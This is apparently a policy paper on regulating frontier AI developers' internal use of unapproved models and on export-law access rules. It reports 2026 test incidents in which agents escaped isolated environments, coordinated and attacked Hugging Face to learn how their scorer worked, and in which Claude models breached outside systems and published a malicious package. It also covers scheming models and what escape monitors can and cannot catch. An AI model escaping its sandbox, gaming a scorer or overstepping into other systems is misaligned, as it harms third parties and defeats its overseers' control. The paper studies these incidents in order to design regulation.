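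Work on the next model includes writing its training software, producing or grading its training data, and choosing which experiments to run. Any harm may stay hidden until that model is in use. The Apollo Research study *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is most concerned with a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. If a company used such a model to automate AI research, the model could gain resources and influence over later models before anyone noticed. The study's other concern is that a company whose research suddenly accelerates could gain enough economic power to disrupt democratic institutions. Both scenarios are forecasts about systems more advanced than those of 2025.

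One model can do all four kinds of work in an afternoon, so the rules have to depend on the task and the model's access. An engineer using the model to fix the company's payroll software is ordinary staff use, but if the same engineer adds code the model wrote to the training software for its successor, that is work on the next model.

### Incidents during testing in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the cyber abilities of several models, including an internal one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about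 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. Hugging Face said the agents wanted the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to five customer datasets.

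METR had unusually good access to what the agents did and wrote, but its investigation was narrow. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They did not investigate earlier incidents in training or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They had to rely on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they considered those agents often unreliable.

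California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges the company endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the attorney general as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

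The case also shows how a state proceeds when no approval rule covers internal use. California is acting after the harm, under its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It is asking for court orders, repayment of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the business-practices law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 in penalties, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, and the orders may matter more than the money.

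OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident, from January. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic said that the same outside partner had built all the tests, and that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

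Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook the outside systems for part of the exercise, but it had withdrawn that explanation by September. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and took reckless steps to finish their tasks. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its surroundings were real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran parts of the episode. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence in these cases.

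### Whether testing should stay exempt

The combined trigger proposed earlier would bar a developer from using an unapproved model except to train or test it, so it would have allowed all of these tests. The incidents are a strong argument against leaving testing unregulated on the grounds that it happens inside the company, since they affected Hugging Face, which was not a customer or a tester and had no chance to refuse.

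These incidents are a much weaker argument for making developers wait for approval before testing. A regulator reading the plans might have believed, as the companies did, that the environments were isolated. The regulator would also have less evidence about the models if testing stopped. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe, and the company has since added tests for it. A better rule would let testing start without approval but attach conditions.

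The first condition should be that someone other than the test's designer checks the isolation. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off as intended. A developer's assurance is not enough, even after a serious incident. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that OpenAI said in August it was tightening its restrictions on internet access, but in September an internal model used a network misconfiguration to get limited access again. OpenAI then paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

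Developers should also have to monitor dangerous tests as they run and be able to stop them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic checked its monitors against the earlier incidents, the monitors that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A regulator should therefore ask both whether a developer has a monitor and what that monitor observes.

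Finally, the developer should report any escape to the regulator within days and keep the records. Anthropic's change of mind suggests an early report will often be wrong about the cause, so the regulator needs the transcripts to judge the cause for itself.

The incidents are weak evidence about ordinary staff use. The companies had set the models to attack computer systems, and Anthropic's models had none of the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The incidents also don't give a reliable failure rate. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six test runs among roughly 141,000 transcripts. That would make them very rare per run, but the search missed the fourth incident, and a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can expect rare failures.

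### Reviews that companies run themselves

Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test a model for scheming before any internal use and give staff only the access their work requires. A dedicated team would supervise day-to-day internal use, and a board would oversee the decisions. Before staff started using a model, the company would describe its abilities and safeguards in a "system card" and share it with cleared employees and the relevant government agencies. The company would also agree emergency plans with the government. These recommendations draw on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which commonly restrict use inside an organisation before a product reaches the market.

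OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models stay in contained environments during research, and the company requires a review before staff can use a model and another before release. For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and monitors its behaviour closely.

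The first of these reviews is well timed for a statutory standstill because it happens before employees start relying on the model. But OpenAI conducts the review and benefits if the model passes. A statute could keep the review and require the company to send the results to a regulator that can refuse internal use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI. If so, a regulator that required a full safety case before any staff use would currently have to refuse every developer or accept weak arguments. It could start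 by requiring specific evidence for each permission.

### A waiting period before work on the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would cover internal use too (Amodei, 2026). It would include risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI systems could improve their successors. Developers would assess a new frontier model when they began training it and again when they began using it internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

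Amodei proposes a speed limit, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to allow the routine help that AI models already give developers, but to prevent a model from building its successor with no human involvement or understanding.

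Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, notes that the model can still do safety and security work during the wait, and that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. A rule that applied only on release would therefore not cover any new model that Anthropic's staff used during the pause.

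Critics think these periods are too short. Häggström calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that a 14-day wait for each of six more generations of models would total only 84 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

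Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports waiting periods but would make them longer. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI's ability to fully automate AI research by about two months, and its ability to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two analyses rest on the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement adds little confidence. Both assess how much a wait would slow AI progress, but for a regulator reviewing one model, it matters more whether the testers can finish before that model has shaped its successor.

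A wait alone does not meet that standard, because it ends whether or not anyone has reached a decision. Anthropic's 14-day wait would end about halfway through a 30-day review. A statute should treat the wait as a minimum and forbid work on the next model until the regulator has expressly approved it.

Staff may use a model before its training ends, as they did with Mythos. If the ban began only when training ended, a developer could use an unfinished version for weeks to build its successor, stop for 14 days, and then resume. The ban should therefore cover unfinished versions, and the minimum wait should start when training ends.

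A developer could also avoid triggering a rule about "significantly greater" capability by improving its model in small steps. Suppose the regulator defines a significant improvement as 10 points on a standard test, and the developer trains three versions in a row that each gain 4 points. None is significantly better than the one before, but the third is 12 points better than the model the developer started with. To prevent this, the regulator should compare each version with the last model it approved for this work.

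### Objections to controlling internal use

Lorica asks whether a ban on AI improving AI would apply to a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or to one that runs experiments and picks the best result. Leicht (2026) complains more broadly in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" AI development means or how it would work. These are good objections to a statute that simply forbids "self-improvement", but they are less persuasive against one that lists prohibited acts. Such a statute could bar an unapproved model from writing code for another model's training, generating or grading its training data, and designing or running experiments to improve it. Both of Lorica's examples would then require an approved model.

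The harder cases involve safety research, which Anthropic's wait exempts. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents, but it also makes the product better. A partial answer is the clean team, an idea from merger control. Staff who used the new model for safety research would not work on capabilities until the regulator had decided. This would be burdensome for a company whose best people do both, and when staff returned to capabilities work, they would still remember what they had learned. The problem is a practical one because Anthropic is now moving more than 100 staff, including senior capability researchers, into safety and security work.

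Enforcement is difficult because internal use leaves few signs that outsiders can see. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which the regulator needs information to start an investigation but can get that information only by investigating. They contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives. Evaluators embedded in an AI company could do something similar.

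Rules that regulate access are easier to enforce, because showing that a model had an account on the training system is much simpler than proving why an employee asked it a question. The rules could require the developer to keep the model disconnected from the code and data for its successor during the review, and an unauthorised connection would itself be a breach. Employees who report a breach also need protection. Kwon and Casper found such protection for certain employees in California's law but not in New York's.

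Developers can also object that they would lose useful research during a standstill. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and its models found many of them. An exception for urgent security repairs would preserve much of that benefit, and researchers would still have the previous model. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

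Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland's upper estimate of five months is right, the longer wait could eventually use up most of a six-month lead. How dangerous that seems depends mostly on how long someone thinks safety research needs and how much they think the lead matters. A regulator could limit the delay by approving a model for research as soon as the minimum wait ended and the evidence was good enough.

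Some proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model for research. Lorica doubts that this would help, because public use may not reveal what happens when a model has access to research tools. The requirement would also expose the public to faults that supervised staff might have found first.

### In-house laboratory tests

American medicine has a large exemption for in-house use. A hospital or commercial laboratory can design its own medical test and run it on patients' samples without FDA clearance, but a company that sells test kits to other laboratories generally needs clearance or approval for all but the simplest kits. The FDA long held that in-house tests were medical devices but mostly chose not to enforce its rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase out that leniency over four years.

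Laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck down the rule in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. The court regarded these tests as professional services performed by laboratories and held that the FDA's power over devices did not cover them. The FDA formally withdrew the rule that September.

The court was interpreting a statute and did not find that in-house use is safe. This limits the analogy an AI developer might draw to argue that running its own model is a way of working and not a product. Laboratories are also subject to a separate federal law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which requires them to be certified and inspected, and to establish the accuracy of their own tests before reporting patients' results. AI developers have no comparable certification system for internal use.

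A test performed "in-house" can also affect people far from the laboratory, which may receive samples from patients across the country and send back results that determine their treatment. A developer that uses an unreleased model to do clients' work is in much the same position. The case's main lesson for drafters is that an agency may lose in court if it tries to extend an old product law to internal activity, so an AI statute should expressly cover the developer's own use.

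### The bank use test

European banking law comes closer to requiring early use. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and a bank can use its own credit-risk models to calculate part of the amount if its supervisor permits it. Under Article 145 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, the bank must have used rating systems that broadly meet the regulation's requirements for its own risk management for at least three years before it gets permission. Article 144 also requires the ratings to play an essential role in decisions such as whether to approve a loan, which supervisors call the use test.

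The requirement discourages a bank from building one model to impress the supervisor and relying on another to make money. It also produces a record that the supervisor can compare with what borrowers actually did. AI regulators need evidence from real work too, and a developer could reasonably argue that a few months of staff use would reveal more than another set of artificial tests.

However, the bank gets no reduction in its capital requirement while it waits. It still calculates the requirement by a method it is already allowed to use, so the public keeps the protection that approval might relax. A poor model could lead the bank to make bad loans, but it can't start a training run or break into another company. Internal use of an AI system may itself be dangerous because the system might do either.

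The use test therefore supports supervised staff use more than a general exemption. A developer could give the new model to 50 employees, have them complete the same tasks with an approved model, and rely on the approved model's answers for anything important. The regulator would get a record of real work, and the company could continue with the approved model if the regulator refused the new one. The use test does not support using the new model early to work on the next one, because the company would then benefit from approval before receiving it.

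### Permission for each kind of use

The four uses can have different rules within the same standstill.

| Internal use | Permission before it starts | Conditions while review is pending |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | None, but advance notice of tests for dangerous abilities | Independent check of isolation, live monitoring and prompt incident reports |
| Ordinary staff use | Clearance, which can come by default if the regulator misses its deadline | A limited group of users, who check each output and keep it out of model training |
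| Agents with access to company systems | Express approval of each type of access | Human consent for irreversible actions, and monitoring that the agent cannot change |
| Work on the next model | Express approval after a minimum wait | No connection to the successor's training code or data |

If a review misses its deadline, allowing ordinary staff use by default is tolerable because the developer can close the accounts and a person has checked the work. A missed deadline should not count as permission for AI agents, since a single action can delete records or alter the systems that would reveal a fault. Which employees may hold accounts, including foreign nationals, is a separate question.

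Approval for agents should also depend on what they are allowed to access and change. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can retrain and reconnect internal systems continuously, without the fixed versions that customers demand. Suppose a regulator approves an agent that can read the company's code, and a month later an engineer lets it change the code as well. The model is the same, but a mistake that used to produce a bad suggestion can now disable a security check. The developer should need new approval for the added access, even if it would not need approval for a small update to the model.

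## Setting rules for access by individuals and through an API

If a developer may give a new model to a limited group during review, the rules have to define that group. American export control law already regulates access person by person, including access by a company's own employees. In June 2026 the government applied it to a commercial AI model for the first time. The developer could not tell which users the restriction covered, so it switched the model off for everyone.

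### Deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern civilian goods, software and technology that leave the United States. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, called a deemed export, counts as a shipment to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in California shows a controlled drawing to an engineer from India, it needs the same permission it would need to send the drawing to India.

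Technology here means information for developing, producing or using a product, such as a blueprint or a manual. A company releases it when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. The person has to learn something by doing so. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the bureau's 2016 explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release.

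US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a category that includes refugees, are exempt from the deemed export rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. Everyone else counts as foreign, even an engineer who has spent ten years at the same company on temporary visas. Many releases of technology need no licence, because the requirement depends on the technology and the country, and the regulations do not cover published information or fundamental research.

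The rule covers the source code that programmers write and read, but not the object code that computers run, presumably because someone who runs a program learns what it does without learning how to build it. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, and sending controlled object code abroad is an ordinary export.

Model weights are hard to classify under this scheme. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, regards them as technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay likewise concludes that giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release. But weights also resemble object code, a comparison Mark and Scher made in the First Amendment context. If a court accepted that comparison for export controls, a developer could give the weights to its foreign staff in California without making a deemed export. A statute can avoid this problem by naming weights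 expressly.

### Access while a licence is pending

An employer has to keep controlled technology from an employee until the Bureau of Industry and Security grants any required licence. Intevac, a California company, did not do this, according to the bureau's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc*. A Russian employee had a login that let him view and print controlled drawings for a product used in making hard disk drives. The first releases of technology to him ran from January to May 2007. Intevac applied for a licence on 5 June, but the bureau alleged three more releases, in June, July and August, while the application was pending. It granted the licence on 20 September, 107 days after the application.

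Intevac disclosed the releases voluntarily and settled in 2014 for $115,000, neither admitting nor denying the allegations. The settlement also covered an unlicensed transfer to its Chinese subsidiary in 2010. Orrick's *U.S. Government Penalizes Company for Alleged "Deemed Export"* (2014) points out that the licence did not protect Intevac from liability for earlier releases. The application made matters worse because it showed that the company knew it needed permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) treated the later releases as an aggravating factor.

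An AI regulator should take the same position. If a developer applies for permission but leaves its engineers' accounts open, eventual clearance should not excuse the early use. Otherwise, as in *Altice*, an applicant confident of approval would have little reason to wait.

Export Law Blog made a good objection to the Intevac charges. The rules at the time defined a release mainly as a visual inspection or a conversation, and handing over a password is neither. Today's regulations require a company to get authorisation before giving someone "access information", such as a password, if it knows that this will result in an unauthorised release. But the regulator may still have to show that the employee would see the technology. An AI statute could make the open account itself a breach, which a regulator could prove from a list of permissions without reconstructing what anyone read.

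An employer should block an employee's access before submitting the application. Removing permission to open a folder is a much stronger safeguard than telling the employee not to open it. The employer should also check for copies in shared drives and email, and keep records showing when access ended. Encryption helps because, under the regulations, being able to reach a properly encrypted file does not count as a release. At an AI developer, an engineer waiting for clearance could keep working with an approved model while the company withheld an account for the new model and the keys to its weights.

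The regulations contain a more detailed model for companies outside the United States that already have permission to hold American technology. One option for sharing it with staff from other countries is to screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel there or continuing payments from there. The company also needs confidentiality agreements, a written security plan and screening records, which it keeps for five years or for the length of the person's employment, whichever is longer. Nationality alone does not bar anyone. For an AI developer worried about theft, screening for these contacts looks like a better test than nationality.

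### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

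An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for a stated transaction, and it takes effect without a public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a broader public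 rule.

The letter to Anthropic was much broader. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. Anthropic therefore needed the same permission to serve a Canadian nurse as a Chinese intelligence officer. The requirement also covered its foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relays Bloomberg's account, lists criminal charges as a possible consequence.

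The letter did not forbid Americans from using the models, since a transfer between two US persons inside the country is not an export. But Anthropic suspended both models for every user because, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It left its other models running.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this was the purpose, and that officials used export control to block a release they wanted to block for Americans too. The official's remarks to Axios support that reading, because the official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were hardened, a concern that has little to do with users' nationality. But both motives may have been real, since Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports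 that officials also worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

The order recalled Fable three days after its release. Customers had already begun building on it, and at least one of them sued.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked what evidence Commerce had used, whether it would treat models with similar abilities the same way and what would persuade it to lift the requirement. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the export statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

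Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, removed the licence requirement for Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

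The second letter did not change Fable 5's status. On paper, Anthropic's foreign engineers could now use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the better-protected version of the same model. This makes some sense if Commerce cared mainly about the number of users, but much less if it was judging which version was more dangerous in a given person's hands.

Commerce withdrew the remaining requirement on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter to block the reported technique. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing capacity for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls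 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents the withdrawal as a result of commitments like these. Commerce had not published a standard Anthropic had to meet, so other developers can't tell which of these steps mattered.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, defended the process before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said an is-informed letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application normally gets. He denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said the government had assessed the risk itself. He added that companies now knew that if they avoided the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409, the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

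That speed is useful in an emergency, but Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises emergency export controls as blunt. The 18-day Anthropic order supports this criticism, since a concern about one way around one model's safeguards led to the removal of two models worldwide.

### Whether an API response releases the model

Commerce's authority over ordinary users depended on a claim it had not made before, that a developer exports something when someone abroad sends a question to its model and receives an answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

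The weights are the easiest part of the system to fit into the regulations, but API customers never receive them. A licence requirement for weights would apply to foreign employees who can open the files, and perhaps to some partners who host the model, but not to a customer in Paris who uses Fable to check a spreadsheet.

#### Earlier opinions on cloud services

The bureau's own advisory opinions suggest that Commerce's export regulations do not cover use of the running model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity for customers to run programs remotely is a service outside the regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider does not have to ask about nationality, but it may not knowingly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons. A 2011 opinion, analysed by Nixon Peabody (2011),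 added that a cloud provider does not become a deemed exporter by employing foreign IT staff.

The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It dealt with customers who use all of a program's features online without downloading it. They send data to an American server, which processes it and returns the result. The bureau found "no export of software". An AI model behind an API works the same way. DeButts (2014) thought the bureau's three opinions showed how providers could lawfully serve foreign users without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on them widely and that they are still on the bureau's website.

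The 2009 and 2014 opinions leave Commerce some room. The 2014 opinion said there "may be export of technology" in such an arrangement but did not explain when. The 2009 opinion warned that different facts could lead to different obligations, and nobody in 2009 was asking about a service that can write attack code on request. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* also found the 2014 distinction odd, since a foreign customer can use a program online just as if it were installed at home. That is a strong policy argument for changing the rule, because if the danger comes from using a model, it matters little where the file is. But Commerce had left the opinions in place.

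The government might have a stronger argument under a provision on software keys. Since December 2024, the regulations have applied the same controls to a key that lets someone use software as to the software itself. An API key also lets a customer use software, but the provision describes "software license keys", and an API customer has no copy of the software to unlock. The argument would also fail unless the model was already a controlled item.

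#### Distillation

Commerce's best reply to the cloud opinions could be that enough of a model's answers amount to the model itself. In distillation, a customer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The customer never sees the weights but may end up with a system that can do much of what the original does. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract its models' abilities in this way.

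The Harvard Law Review essay answers this by citing how the bureau treats object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a deemed export. The possibility of laborious copying therefore does not by itself count as a release.

Distillation takes a great many answers, so the risk of it would justify a limit on bulk collection, but not a licence requirement for a single question about a contract. A regulator could, for example, require permission when related accounts collect more than a million answers in a month, with a lower threshold for a model's most sensitive abilities. Nationality is also a poor guide to this risk, because an American company could collect the answers and send the copied model abroad.

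#### Dangerous answers

A model's answer can also be technology itself, which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a controlled cyber tool might qualify. The answer clearly reaches the user, so this theory avoids the dispute over whether the model itself has been transferred.

But it covers only some answers. The letter restricted the models by name, and Mayer Brown observes that it did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. To justify blocking every question from every foreign person, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous requests from the rest. Rozenshtein thinks the dispute would then become a factual one about how well the filters worked.

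The two provisions Commerce cited raise further doubts. One allows the bureau to require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for extending the rule to every foreign person. The other provision authorises interim controls on emerging technology, and Congress set a process for such controls.

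Anthropic could also have cited the exemption for software that a company has already made widely available. That defence would have been awkward, because if answering questions does not hand over the model, three days of public access to Fable did not publish it either.

Under the rules at the time, the case for treating ordinary API use as an export was weak. The Commerce Department had a stronger case for treating particular answers as exports, and its strongest case concerned employees who handled the model's weights.

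### Attempts to fill the gap

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, though Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. Whether the rule was rescinded or just not enforced matters little for API customers, because it covered weights and not remote use of a model. But because the administration abandoned the rule, Commerce had no published list entry to cite in 2026, and it had publicly called the rule harmful to innovation.

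The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and it was still pending in June. It would let the bureau regulate remote access to items that the export rules already cover. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Even if the bill became law, the government would need to establish that the model was a controlled item.

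In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, including through data centres in third countries. The announcement covers renting chips to train a model but not querying a finished model, so the June dispute could arise again with the next model.

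Sanctions law is another possibility because it can cover services as well as exports. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and the Harvard Law Review essay considers this option legally weaker than export control.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. According to TechSpot, the company claimed that each day without Fable was reducing its chances of survival. It also has employees in Canada, so even a perfectly accurate nationality filter would have cut off some of its staff.

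According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion LegalTech claims a contractual right to use the model, argues that the order went beyond the export statutes, and invokes the protection for informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

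Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, and no ruling on the legal claim has been reported. The withdrawal lets the government argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that officials may impose the requirement again, and Kessler's testimony would support that argument. Until a court rules, developers have to plan as if the government has this power, though it may not. Few would test it by refusing to comply, because the penalties for being wrong are severe.

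An AI statute could regulate access itself by forbidding a developer to "let any person submit a request to" a covered model without permission. A regulator would then not have to prove that an answer contains the model or that anything crossed a border.

### Telling users apart

Rules for individual users work when the developer knows who each user is. An ordinary account may show an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Two colleagues in Texas may both have Brazilian passports and American bank cards, but one may be a permanent resident while the other has a work visa. The June letter would have covered only the colleague with the visa. Anthropic would have needed immigration documents to tell them apart, and by its own account it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

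Access rules are harder still to apply to business customers. A bank may connect to the API with a single key and pass on requests from 5,000 employees, so the developer sees only one customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign staff may reach a restricted model through internal tools, autonomous agents or software that switches to the newest model automatically. Some of these employees may not know which model they are using.

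A rule for individuals therefore has to bind the customer too. The bank could keep a list of approved users, attach an identifier to each request, and let the regulator check the identifiers against the list. If the bank uses an agent, everyone who can give it instructions should count as a responsible user. Otherwise one approved employee could set up an agent that takes requests from the whole department.

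The second June letter approved organisations, which avoided much of the difficulty. Once a hospital was on the list, its foreign employees could use Mythos too, so nobody had to sort staff by citizenship. The developer only had to confirm that the request came from the hospital. The weakness is that the regulator then relies on the hospital to control its own accounts.

| Permission attaches to | What the developer must check | Where it fits | Main weakness |
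|---|---|---|---|
| A named person | Identity, employer and task | Staff use and small trials | Much paperwork for large groups |
| An organisation | The contract, and that requests come from its systems | Partner access | Depends on the partner's control of its accounts |
| A location | Where each request comes from | Services open in some countries only | Users can disguise their location |
| A nationality | Citizenship and immigration status | Weights and other controlled technology | Unworkable for most public accounts |

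During a standstill, the rules should approve the developer's own staff by name and outside partners by organisation. Restrictions based on nationality should mostly be left to export law. If a model can help someone attack a power station, it can help an American do so too, and a foreign safety researcher may be the person best able to find the fault. If the regulator is worried about espionage, it could require the screening for foreign contacts that the export regulations already describe.

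Access rules work much better when they are set before release. The developer can then keep every account closed until it has checked the user, whereas after release it has to find the accounts it should close. If its checks misclassify one user in 1,000, it will probably make no mistakes on a list of 200 people, but about 200,000 across 200 million accounts. Some people will wrongly lose access and others will wrongly keep it. A statute should therefore require the developer to have working identity checks before the first account opens and to demonstrate them to the regulator.

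The list also needs a rule against relaying, where an approved user submits requests for someone who isn't approved. A colleague who writes questions for an approved lawyer to paste into the model is using it, while a colleague who only reads a memo the lawyer drafted with it is not. Treating whoever chooses the request as a user would cover relaying, and unusually heavy traffic from one account would be a reason to check for it. The regulator will still miss some cases, because people in the same office can pass along requests in conversation.

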